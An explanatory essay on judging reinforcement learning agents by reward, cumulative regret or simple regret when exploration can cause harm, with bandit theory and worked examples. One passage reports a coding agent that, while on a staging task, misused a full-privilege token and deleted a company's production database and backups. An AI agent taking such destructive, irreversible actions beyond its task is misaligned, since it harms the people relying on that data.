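# Regret and reward as standards for reinforcement learning when exploration can cause harm

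## Learning by trial and error, and how reward and regret are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying things and observing the results. The program is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. At first it doesn't know what its actions will lead to, so it has to try them to find out, and some do damage. A robot helicopter that tests an unfamiliar manoeuvre may crash. Researchers disagree about how to grade an agent that learns this way. Some judge it by the reward it earns, some by everything it lost while learning, and some want a separate check on harm or on irreversible mistakes.

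Part of that disagreement is real and part is only a difference of bookkeeping. Telling them apart takes a few definitions.

### Agents, bandits and Markov decision processes

A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the sum averaged over the environment's randomness.

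The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. The agent faces a fixed set of options, called arms, each with an average payoff that the agent does not know. In each round it pulls one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. Pulling an arm does not change the arms, so every round offers the same choice.

In most tasks, mistakes are harder to recover from because an action affects what the agent can do later. The usual model for these tasks is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the environment is always in some state, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. For a delivery drone, the state might be its position, speed and battery charge. Many tasks are also divided into *episodes*, or runs of the task, and the environment resets to its start after each one. In a simulator, this reset restores a drone that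 has crashed, but a real drone stays damaged.

An agent that always repeats whatever has worked best so far may never return to a good arm that happened to give a low reward on its first pull. So it has to *explore*, which means taking actions that look inferior in order to learn about them. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls exploration "costly and dangerous" because the agent gives up reward it could have had at once and may enter a trap from which it cannot recover. Common methods explore by acting at random in a small share of rounds, or by treating an untested action as being as good as the evidence allows. Neither method checks whether an untested action might do harm.

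### Cumulative regret, simple regret and no-regret

Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, and μ* for that of the best arm. If the agent pulls arms a₁, a₂, …, aₙ over n rounds, its *cumulative regret* is

R(n) = n·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₙ)].

Regret is the total that the best arm would have earned, minus what the agent's own choices earned, with both totals calculated from average payoffs. Take two arms that pay 0.5 and 0.6 on average. An agent that pulls the weaker arm 200 times in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20. Because the calculation uses averages, it does not count the luck of individual draws. For an MDP, Murphy compares policies instead of arms, subtracting the agent's expected total reward from that of the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the true environment.

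*Simple regret* ignores the learning period. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, let the agent try arms for n rounds and then ask it to recommend one arm, J. Its simple regret is

r(n) = μ* − μ(J).

In the two-armed example, an agent that ends by recommending the 0.6 arm has zero simple regret, whether it pulled the weaker arm 200 times or 900.

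The last term, *no-regret*, is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) defines an algorithm as no-regret if its expected regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero. This is also called sublinear regret, because the total can grow forever as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In an example from Leike, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 10 mistakes in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million. The agent is no-regret because its average loss goes to zero, even though it never stops pulling the bad arm.

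A no-regret agent can also do badly for a long time. In another of Leike's examples, one arm always gives a reward of slightly less than 1, say 0.99. Among 100 other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. An agent that settles for the 0.99 arm loses 0.01 every round compared with the best arm, so its regret is linear. *Thompson sampling* draws one possible environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, then acts as if that environment were the true one. Here it tries about half of the 100 arms before it finds the best one. Over 100 rounds, the agent that settled loses 1, while Thompson sampling loses about 50. Thompson sampling takes about 5,000 rounds to catch up.

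### Why reward and regret agree in one fixed environment

Fix a single environment. Let V* be the expected total reward of the best policy over some stretch of time, and V(π) that of a policy π. Then

regret of π = V* − V(π).

V* depends on the environment and not on what the agent does, so if one policy earns 10 more than another, its regret is 10 less. Ranking policies from highest expected reward to lowest therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest expected regret to highest. This equivalence allows *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) to introduce expected total regret as an "equivalent measure" and use it because it is more convenient. Regret is more convenient because a total reward of 480 means little until one knows whether the best possible total was 500 or 5,000. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) presents regret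 as a way to normalise reward, so that one can compare a policy's performance across different problems.

Using regret as the standard therefore adds no caution by itself. Regret is calculated from the reward, so it includes harm only if the designer has entered harm into the reward as a negative number, and it gives that number the same weight.

When the environment is uncertain, minimising expected regret and maximising expected reward still lead to the same agent if the designer uses the same probabilities over possible environments for both. Expected regret is the average of V* over those environments minus the average of V(π), and the first average is a constant that the agent cannot affect. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make this point for planners who want to keep costs down, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018)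 includes a derivation of the same result for a more general regret rule.

### Where they part

Reward and regret differ in whether losses during learning count, whether performance is averaged across unknown environments or judged in the worst one, and what the agent is compared with.

Bubeck and colleagues contrast two kinds of test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, a wrong treatment seriously harms the patients, so every loss during the trial counts. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling any cares about the final product, so simple regret is the better measure. This assumes that the test creams are harmless. If one could burn the skin, losses during testing would count there too. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the same distinction between regret, which counts the reward at every step, and "PAC-error" (for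 "probably approximately correct"), which measures only the quality of the policy that the agent builds after a period of probing.

The two aims also conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the more slowly its simple regret can shrink. To become sure of the best arm as fast as possible, the agent has to keep pulling every arm a fixed share of the time, but keeping cumulative regret low limits its pulls of the weak arms to a number that grows with the logarithm of n. Simple regret falls exponentially with n if the agent pulls all arms equally, but at best polynomially if its cumulative regret is logarithmic. In long runs, an agent that spares its test subjects the weak arms therefore ends up less sure which arm is best. For small or moderate n, however, Bubeck and colleagues found that some strategies with low cumulative regret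 also did better on simple regret.

**Averaging or taking the worst case.** Sometimes nobody has credible probabilities for the possible environments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares three rules for such cases. Here w(c, s) denotes the value of choice c if the true situation is s.

- Expected value: choose c to maximise the average of w(c, s) over s, using one's probabilities.
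- Maximin: choose c to maximise the smallest value of w(c, s) over all s.
- Minimax regret: choose c to minimise the largest value, over all s, of [best possible w in s] − w(c, s).

The benchmark in the regret rule varies from one situation to the next. It therefore does not cancel as a constant when we take the maximum over situations, so the ranking by regret can differ from the ranking by reward.

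Anderson and Zachary explain why planners like minimax regret. If one scenario is a disaster whatever anyone does, maximin bases the whole decision on tiny differences between the options in that scenario, whereas regret subtracts the unavoidable loss. When they drew costs at random for three options and two equally likely scenarios, the average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under the rule that minimises the worst cost (0.343).

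Training an agent to minimise worst-case regret instead of maximising expected reward can change the goal it learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that learns to search mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy of running to that corner scores well on average because mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare. They proved that training for high expected reward can leave such a policy in place if those mazes are rarer than the training's margin of error. Training to minimise worst-case regret rules the policy out, if the optimisation works as it should, because the policy's worst case is a maze with the cheese elsewhere. In their experiments, the regret-based methods did better but still sometimes failed.

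*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives a small example. One policy earns 75 in every environment. Five others each average 80 when all environments are equally likely, but each fails in some of them. Someone maximising expected reward would choose one of the five, while someone using minimax regret would choose the policy that always earns 75.

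Regret, unlike total reward, is measured against a benchmark. In an MDP, an agent's early actions affect which state it is in later, so the benchmark can be either a policy that acted well from the start or the best policy from the agent's current state. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) uses the term "expected state regret" for the difference in value between the state the best policy would have reached and the state the agent did reach. In its example, the agent makes a wrong choice in the first period and enters a state it never leaves, while a better choice would have brought a reward of 1 forever. The agent soon acts exactly as the best policy would in that state, so it makes no more mistakes by the second benchmark, but it keeps losing reward compared with a policy that acted well from the start. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016)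 points out that most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

A similar choice arises when other parties react to the agent, as when rivals respond to the prices it sets. *External regret* compares the agent with the best fixed policy, assuming the rivals would have charged the same prices. *Policy regret* uses the prices they would have charged in response to that policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats policy regret as the natural benchmark against opponents who adapt.

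### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 1,000 rounds and chooses between two options in each. It knows that option A gives a reward of 0.5 per round, but option B is untested. B is either good, giving 0.6 per round, or harmful. If B is harmful, a single try reveals this and the agent can return to A, but its total reward will be 20 lower than if it had stayed with A throughout.

| Plan | Reward if B is good | Reward if B is harmful | Regret if B is good | Regret if B is harmful |
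|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try B | 500 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Try B once, then keep the better option | 600 | 480 | 0 | 20 |

Under minimax regret, the agent tries B because its worst regret is 20 if it tries B and 100 if it does not. Under maximin, it does not try B because its worst total reward is 480 if it tries B and 500 if it does not. Minimax regret selected the steady 75 over a gamble earlier, but it selects the gamble here because the agent could lose more by missing out on B than by trying it.

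Suppose the designer thinks that B has a 5% chance of being good. Trying B changes the expected reward by 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20 = −14, so an agent that maximises expected reward does not try it. Expected regret is 19 for trying B and 5 for not trying it, so minimising expected regret leads to the same choice by the same margin. Disagreement comes from whether a standard uses the 5% or ignores it. With these payoffs, trying B is worthwhile on average if its chance of being good exceeds one in six, so the decision depends heavily on whether the designer has any grounds for the 5% estimate.

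Small changes to the set-up can change the answers. With 100 rounds instead of 1,000, missing a good B adds at most 10 to regret, and the minimax-regret agent no longer tries it. An agent that chooses at random can have a lower worst-case expected regret than either plan gives. Manski gives a formula for dividing a population between two treatments to minimise the worst regret, and with 1,000 rounds it assigns five sixths to B. A single agent can instead try B with probability 5/6, which gives an expected regret of about 16.7 whether B is good or bad. Simple regret favours trying B in every version, even if the harm were 20,000, because it depends only on which option the agent ends up with.

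Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can also depend on a third that the agent does not take, a defect that Anderson and Zachary stress. Suppose there is also a plan C, which commits the agent for the whole run and earns 300 if B is good and 700 if B is harmful. The worst regret is now 200 for never trying B, 220 for trying it, and 300 for C. The agent therefore switches to never trying B, although B is no more dangerous than before and the agent does not choose C. Adding C would not change the ranking of the first two plans by expected reward.

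All of these calculations measure harm and reward in the same unit. A loss of 20 counts the same as 200 rounds with 0.1 less reward each, which may be reasonable for money but is much harder to defend for an injury. A designer who caps expected harm at 10 rules out the trial at 5% odds, where the expected harm is 19, however large the reward from B might be. The calculations also hold only if the agent can return to A. If a bad try permanently prevented that, the regret from trying would be far larger.

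These difficulties have led to four views of how to judge an agent that may do harm while it learns. Some researchers judge it by expected total reward, which includes a penalty for harm, and accept exploration only where it is likely to gain more reward than it loses. Others use cumulative regret, which counts the reward lost through every mistake the agent makes while learning, compared with the best policy for the true environment. A third group wants a limit on harm that is separate from the reward, so that no amount of reward can justify exceeding it. A fourth holds that the agent must above all avoid mistakes it cannot undo, because the usual guarantees of low regret assume that it can recover.

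## The case for judging the agent by reward

Researchers who judge a learning agent by reward alone disagree about which rewards count. Some evaluate only the trained policy and treat training as computing time. Others count everything the agent earns over its lifetime, including its losses while learning, and average the total over the environments it might be in.

### Judging only the finished policy

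When a drone learns to fly in a simulator, a crash uses only a moment of computer time, as does a good landing. If the designer penalizes the learner for crashes, it will avoid the manoeuvres it knows least about, and the policy that eventually flies a real drone may be worse. A similar case led Bubeck and colleagues to simple regret. Go programs of the time picked a move by simulating many continuations, with search rules built to keep cumulative regret low, although a bad move takes no more computation to simulate than a good one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) applies the same argument to *Monte Carlo tree search*, a family of planning methods that sample possible continuations before choosing an action. A search scored by simple regret can keep testing a doubtful move until it has confirmed that the move is bad, which improves its final recommendation.

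In *best-arm identification*, the agent only has to name the best arm at the end. One method is Successive Rejects, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes. With K arms it runs K − 1 phases, and after each phase it drops the arm with the lowest average so far. After n pulls its simple regret is of order

exp(−c·n / (H ln K)), where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the weaker arms.

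Here c is a constant and Δ is the gap between an arm's average and the best arm's average. If nine of ten arms have a gap of 0.1, H is 900 and the agent needs some multiple of 900 × ln 10 (about 2,070) pulls. Halving the gaps quadruples the number of pulls.

A disastrous arm hardly slows the method, because a large gap adds little to H. But the agent has to pull every arm throughout the first phase before it can drop any. With ten arms and 10,000 pulls in total, it pulls the worst arm about 400 times, which is fine in a simulator but indefensible when each pull is a treatment given to a hospital patient.

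### Why low cumulative regret slows identification

The conflict between the two kinds of regret comes from unlucky runs. In their proof, Bubeck and colleagues consider bandits whose arms give a reward of either 0 or 1, and an algorithm whose cumulative regret stays below a constant C times some function ε(n) on every such bandit.

1. Suppose the best arm, which pays with probability μ₁, happens to pay nothing every time the agent pulls it. Over k pulls, the chance of this is (1 − μ₁)^k.
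2. The agent now sees exactly what it would see if the arm were worthless. Its regret guarantee also covers the bandit in which the arm really is worthless, so it can't keep pulling it. On average it can afford at most C·ε(n)/μ₂ pulls, where μ₂ is the payoff of the next-best arm. A low-regret agent therefore keeps k small, and a small k makes the unlucky run fairly likely.
3. The worst arm can also pay nothing on every pull, and the regret guarantee limits the number of those pulls in the same way.
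4. When both runs happen together, the agent has only zeros from the best arm and only zeros from the worst. Swapping the two arms would not change its data, so across the two arrangements it misses the best arm at least half the time, whatever rule it uses to make its recommendation.

Multiplying these together gives a lower bound on the simple regret. For any three or more arms with different averages below 1, some arrangement of them leaves the agent with an expected simple regret of at least (Δ/2)·e^(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. Setting ε(n) to ln n gives the polynomial rate mentioned earlier, and setting it to n gives the exponential one. An arm that succeeds 60% of the time has a 1% chance of failing five times in a row, and about a one in 90 million chance of failing twenty times in a row.

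The theorem may matter little in practice. *Upper confidence bound* algorithms pull the arm with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for having few pulls. With ten arms, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and 100,000 rounds, Bubeck and colleagues' formulas guarantee an expected simple regret below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if the agent pulls all arms equally and recommends the one with the best average. If the agent uses an upper confidence bound algorithm (at a standard setting of the bonus) and recommends its most-pulled arm, the guarantee is about 10⁻⁷. No designer would notice the difference, so the theorem is a weak reason to let an agent do damage while it learns. A better reason to ignore losses in training is that they harm nobody when the agent trains in a simulator.

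### Pricing exploration by the value of information

Lifetime reward suits an agent that has to learn while it acts. The designer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment the agent might be in, and the agent updates it as results come in. The aim is the highest expected sum of rewards, averaged over the prior. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces this aim to much of the early work on bandits.

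An agent judged by reward needs no separate rule for exploration. Trying an untested action lowers expected reward now, but it may improve later choices. The agent tries the action if the expected improvement, called the *value of information*, is larger than the expected loss. It includes possible harm in the same calculation by multiplying the harm's probability by its size.

How far ahead the agent looks makes a great difference. Many models use a *discount factor* β below 1, which weights the reward t rounds ahead by βᵗ, so that the future as a whole counts for about 1/(1 − β) rounds. Take again the untested option B from the worked example, which either pays 0.1 more per round than the safe option or does harm costing 20 once. If q is the probability that B is good, trying it pays when

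q × 0.1/(1 − β) > (1 − q) × 20.

With β = 0.99, q has to exceed two thirds. With β = 0.999 it has to exceed only one sixth, and with β = 0.9999 about 2%. A more patient agent accepts a larger risk of harm because it benefits from a discovery for longer. If the harm rises to 20,000, however, q has to exceed 99.5% for the agent with β = 0.999. Simple regret would favour the trial at any odds, so lifetime reward is a much more cautious standard.

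The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has drawn the natural conclusion: designers need to put extra dampers on exploration only if they worry that the agent cannot make this calculation properly. Otherwise a damper just stops it from making trials that are worth their risk. Shah adds that designers can also supply the information in some other way, for instance from people, which spares the agent the losses that exploring would bring. (Other researchers dispute what a trained agent's exploration would serve in the first place.)

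Even for bandits, the exact calculation soon becomes enormous. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes the agent's situation by four numbers, the successes and failures on each arm. These can take about 4.6 million combinations over 100 rounds and about 42 billion over 1,000. Jacko shows that computers can solve much larger problems of this kind exactly than people commonly believe. But ten arms over 100 rounds already give about 3 × 10²² combinations, and a real drone's problem is far more complicated than choosing among ten arms. Any agent in practical use therefore has to approximate, and if its approximation misses a rare, severe harm, it will underestimate the risk of exploring in the cases where accuracy matters most.

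### Optimal agents that stop learning

Even an agent that calculates perfectly can settle on the worse option forever, which economists call *incomplete learning*. Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010).

A small example shows how this happens. The agent knows that a familiar arm gives a reward of 1 in 45% of rounds. A new arm gives a reward of 1 in 60% of rounds, but the agent starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its discount factor is 0.9. If its first try of the new arm fails, its estimate of the success rate drops to 1/3. Another try is still worthwhile because a success would bring the estimate back up to 1/2. After a second failure, the estimate is 1/4. One more try would reduce immediate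 reward by 0.20 on average, which is more than the discounted gain the agent expects from possibly discovering that the arm is good. So the agent returns to the familiar arm, where it learns nothing about the new one and never has a reason to switch back. The first two tries both fail 16% of the time. In those cases the agent loses an average of 0.15 in every later round, so its regret is linear.

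The agent has made no mistake in its reasoning. When arms are independent and reward is discounted, the best possible policy is to pull the arm with the highest *Gittins index*. An arm's index is the fixed payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and continuing with the arm, with the freedom to stop at any time. The index includes a bonus for what further pulls might reveal, but it changes only when the agent pulls that arm. If bad luck pushes the best arm's index below another arm's, and the other arm then performs steadily, the agent keeps pulling the other arm and never corrects the error.

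An agent can keep acting without learning anything from its actions. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. The curves cross at p = 1, where half the customers buy either way, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing from any number of sales. The best price is about 0.78 under one curve and 1.33 under the other, so a seller who stays at 1 permanently gives up 6 to 8% of the attainable revenue. A seller who maximises only the profit on the next sale can get stuck at this kind of price. McLennan had shown in 1984 that the same can happen to a seller who plans ahead optimally, with discounting.

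*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that an optimal decision maker normally fails to learn the truth in a large class of problems. The decision maker picks a number, such as a price, and observes a result that is a linear function of that number plus noise. It has to keep varying the number to learn the slope of the line. Once it is fairly sure of its choice, a small variation sacrifices little reward, but the information gained is worth even less, so the variation fades before the slope is known. The paper proves that, for every discount factor below 1, an optimal decision maker fails to learn the true line at almost all parameter values that meet the paper's regularity conditions. If it starts out certain that those conditions hold, it knows in advance that its strategy will not reveal the truth.

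Jacko separates the research on bandits into schools that disagree about whether this is a defect. In the school that began with Herbert Robbins, the agent must eventually find the better arm, and the reward it collects along the way is secondary. The schools of Donald Berry and John Gittins let the agent trade learning against reward, at a rate that its horizon or discount factor sets. By their standard, the agent that gave up after two failures made the right choice given what it knew and was unlucky.

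Greater patience shrinks the problem. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, start from a plan that any agent could follow, which is to pull each arm m times and then keep the one with the best average. Let H = 1/(1 − β) be the agent's effective horizon. The trials reduce total reward by at most a constant times m. The remaining error in the averages reduces it by about 1/√m per round, or H/√m in all. Choosing m = H^(2/3) makes both losses of order H^(2/3), which is H^(−1/3) per round. Under its own prior, an optimal agent expects to lose no more than this, so multiplying its horizon by 1,000 cuts the bound on its loss per round by a factor of ten. Fudenberg and He also prove that if the prior spreads its probability smoothly enough, the loss per round goes to zero in every possible environment, not just on average. For an agent with a fixed number of rounds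 and no discounting, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) extends the regret guarantees of an index strategy to the exact Bayesian policy when there are two arms with normally distributed rewards.

The condition on the prior is the weak point. In Fudenberg and He's counterexample, arm A always gives a reward of 1/2 and arm B always gives 1. The agent starts out 90% sure that A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0, and spreads the other 10% over all possibilities. It pulls A forever, whatever the discount factor. It plans to test B only if A gives a reward other than 1/2, since that would refute its main hypothesis. A never does, and each reward of 1/2 makes the agent more confident that B always gives 0. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) goes further, with priors that can keep a Bayesian agent on any arm with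 a positive expected reward.

Discounting can also cause linear regret in an environment the agent fully knows. Leike notes that this can happen even with the optimal discounted policy, if the environment does not allow recovery. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values a payment of 1 in every round at 5 in total, so it would rather take 10 now and nothing afterwards.

An agent that stops exploring has some appeal for someone whose main concern is harm, because it also stops doing damage by exploring. But whether it stops in time depends on its prior. The agent leaves patients on a worse drug if its prior is too pessimistic about a good one, and it prescribes a dangerous drug if its prior is too optimistic about that drug.

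### Can the risk be moved out of the real world?

Judging only the finished policy makes sense if training hurts nobody and if what the agent learns there holds elsewhere. Simulators usually meet the first condition. For the second, let e be the largest error that the simulator makes about the expected total reward of any policy. Then

real shortfall ≤ simulated shortfall + 2e.

The factor of 2 is there because the simulator's estimate can be too high for the selected policy and too low for the one that should have been selected. More exploration in the simulator reduces the simulated shortfall but doesn't reduce e. Suppose a gust that isn't in the simulator brings down one real flight in 10,000, and each crash reduces the reward by 5,000. That adds 0.5 per flight to the error for any policy exposed to the gust, and a million simulated flights won't reveal it. More thorough exploration can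 even lead to a worse policy in the real world, since it is more likely to find policies that score well only because of the simulator's errors. A simulator can still provide a cautious policy to start from in the real world, which affects how much real experience the agent needs.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method meant to avoid the need to visit dangerous states by asking people about imagined ones. ReQueST uses a learned model of how the environment responds to actions to generate sequences of behaviour. It chooses sequences for which its reward predictions are most uncertain, as well as those with the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward or the most novelty. A user labels each step with a reward, and an agent acts on the reward predictions only once they are good enough. In a simple navigation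 task with a trap that the older methods never encountered in training, ReQueST reduced the crash rate from about 90% to zero, while the older methods still crashed in 70 to 90% of runs.

Those tests used simulated users and simulated environments with fairly simple dynamics. ReQueST also needs a model of the environment, which Leike and Reddy suggest learning from random behaviour or safe demonstrations by experts. Random behaviour is dangerous near a ditch, and safe demonstrations contain few examples of driving into one, so the model is likely to be least accurate near the danger. The method removes much of the harm of learning what people consider bad, but leaves a good part of the problem of learning what actions lead to.

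For agents built on language models, the usual counterpart of a simulator is a *sandbox*, an isolated computer system that developers can reset after each attempt. If the agent deletes every file, they can restore them. A sandbox can run the same software as the real system, so commands behave as they would outside. The main difference is that it has no customers who need the data or colleagues who are halfway through changing it. Deleting and rebuilding is a quick way to fix things in a sandbox, so a policy can learn to do it.

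If the developer freezes the model at release, a bad result in one task does not change the agent's behaviour in the next, although the agent may still run an unfamiliar command within a task to see what the command does. If the developer keeps training the model on live use, it tries out actions on real users. Cumulative losses then matter again, as they did for the patients in a drug trial, so simple regret is the wrong measure.

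The separation between a test system and the real one can also fail. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. The founder said the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, and had misused an access token with full privileges. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

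The agent made this error while trying to complete a task, not while exploring to learn what the command would do. If anything, it gathered too little information. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* takes its title from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an error whether or not it can identify the real cause. But checking which database the command would delete would have taken almost no effort, and an agent that valued information correctly would have checked.

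## The case for counting every mistake as regret

Suppose a hospital has two treatments for a disease. One cures 50% of patients and the other cures 60%, but the doctors don't know which is which. They enrol 1,000 patients and give each treatment to half of them. On average, 50 more patients go uncured than if everyone had received the better treatment. Under simple regret, that loss counts as zero as long as the doctors recommend the better treatment afterwards. A patient who received the worse treatment would probably disagree, since what the doctors learned from her case helps only later patients.

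Cumulative regret gives a trial patient's loss the same weight as any later patient's. This matters even more with a rare disease, because the patients in the trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever have it.

Lifetime reward counts her loss too, but it averages over the designer's prior. The last section's agent was optimal by that standard and still permanently abandoned the better option after two unlucky tries. Researchers who prefer regret want a guarantee that holds in the patients' actual environment, whatever the prior.

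### From clinical trials to a measure of ignorance

The idea of learning while treating goes back to Thompson (1933), whose *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* showed how small samples from different treatments could guide the next steps of research. Thompson sampling, the method named after him, assigns fewer and fewer patients to a treatment that keeps failing but never rules it out completely.

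The measure came later, in Robbins's *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). Robbins imagined a player who has two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. The player only wants the largest expected total and never has to say which coin is better. Robbins subtracted the player's long-run rate of heads from the better coin's rate and called the difference the loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". Multiplied by the number of tosses, this loss is essentially today's cumulative regret.

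He tried the measure on a simple rule: keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it loses 50 cents in the worst case. But when the coins land heads 50% and 60% of the time, the rule loses 4.4 cents per toss, only slightly less than the 5 cents lost by picking at random. A player following the rule uses only the last toss, and so never learns which coin is better.

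Robbins then gave a rule that does learn. Before play begins, the player marks some rounds for coin A and others for coin B, and in all remaining rounds tosses the coin with the better average so far. The marked rounds become rarer but never stop, so both averages approach the true rates while the marked rounds shrink to a negligible share of the total. Robbins showed that the average loss goes to zero for every pair of coins, so the rule is no-regret.

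Robbins left open how fast the loss could shrink. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024), nobody knew the smallest achievable long-run regret until he and Tze Leung Lai found it in 1985. Their work also introduced the upper confidence bound.

### How optimism keeps regret low

An upper confidence bound algorithm treats each arm as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. In the version that Auer and colleagues analysed in 2002, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent proceeds as follows.

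1. It pulls each arm once.
2. In round t, it computes a score for each arm: the arm's average reward so far, plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / s), where s is the number of times it has pulled that arm.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest score, records the reward and goes back to step 2.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the agent has pulled one arm 900 times with an average of 0.6, and the other 100 times with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.12 and 0.37, so the scores are 0.72 and 0.87. The agent pulls the weaker arm, because 100 pulls are too few to be confident that it is weaker. Each further pull shrinks that arm's bonus. If the averages stay near the true rates, the two scores become equal once the weaker arm has had about 250 of the first 1,000 pulls. Over a million rounds, the weaker arm gets only about 2,500 pulls, so the agent makes about ten times as many mistakes in a thousand times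 as many rounds.

The proof that regret grows only logarithmically starts from a round in which the agent pulls a weaker arm. Let Δ be the gap between that arm's true average and the best arm's, and T the total number of rounds. At least one of these statements must then be true:

- The best arm has been so unlucky that even its score is no higher than its true average.
- The weaker arm has been so lucky that its observed average exceeds its true average by more than the bonus.
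- The agent has pulled the weaker arm fewer than 8 ln T / Δ² times, so its bonus may still be larger than half the gap.

If all three were false, the best arm's score would be above its true average. The weaker arm's score would be at most its true average plus two bonuses, which total no more than Δ. The best arm would therefore have the higher score, and the agent would not have pulled the weaker one.

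The size of the bonus makes the two kinds of luck rare. In round t, each has a probability of at most 1/t³. Even over an endless run, these probabilities add up to about 1.2 for each kind. Luck therefore accounts for only a few pulls in total, and the remaining mistakes number at most about 8 ln T / Δ². Each costs Δ, so the regret from that arm is at most

8 ln T / Δ, plus a small constant.

For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the guarantee is about 1,105, compared with roughly 250 in the calculation above. Ren and Zhang point out that the constant 8 is larger than necessary, since the best possible constant for this kind of score is 1/2.

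Optimism works because pulling an arm loses nothing if the arm is as good as its score, and usually lowers the score if it isn't. The logarithm in the bonus also keeps the agent from abandoning an arm permanently. While the agent neglects an arm, s stays fixed and ln t keeps growing, so the bonus rises until the agent tries the arm again. A good treatment that failed its first few patients therefore gets another chance, which the optimal discounted agent denied it. But the agent also keeps returning to bad treatments, at longer and longer intervals.

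### The smallest possible price

Lai and Robbins proved that no algorithm can avoid these return visits and still do well everywhere. Their bound covers every algorithm that is *consistent*, meaning that on every bandit in the class its regret grows more slowly than any power of T, even a tiny one. Without this condition, a doctor who always prescribes the same treatment would refute the bound whenever that treatment happened to be the best. For arms that either succeed or fail, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives the bound as follows: in the long run, regret is at least ln T multiplied by the sum, over the weaker arms, of

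Δ / kl(μ, μ*), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here μ is the weaker arm's success rate and μ* the best arm's. The quantity kl(p, q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much evidence one result gives, on average, that the true rate is p and not q. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6,

kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204,

and 0.1/0.0204 is about 4.9. The unavoidable regret is therefore about 4.9 × ln T. In a million rounds that comes to roughly 68 units, or 680 uses of the worse treatment. The theorem describes the limit as T grows, so at a million rounds this is a good estimate and not a strict minimum.

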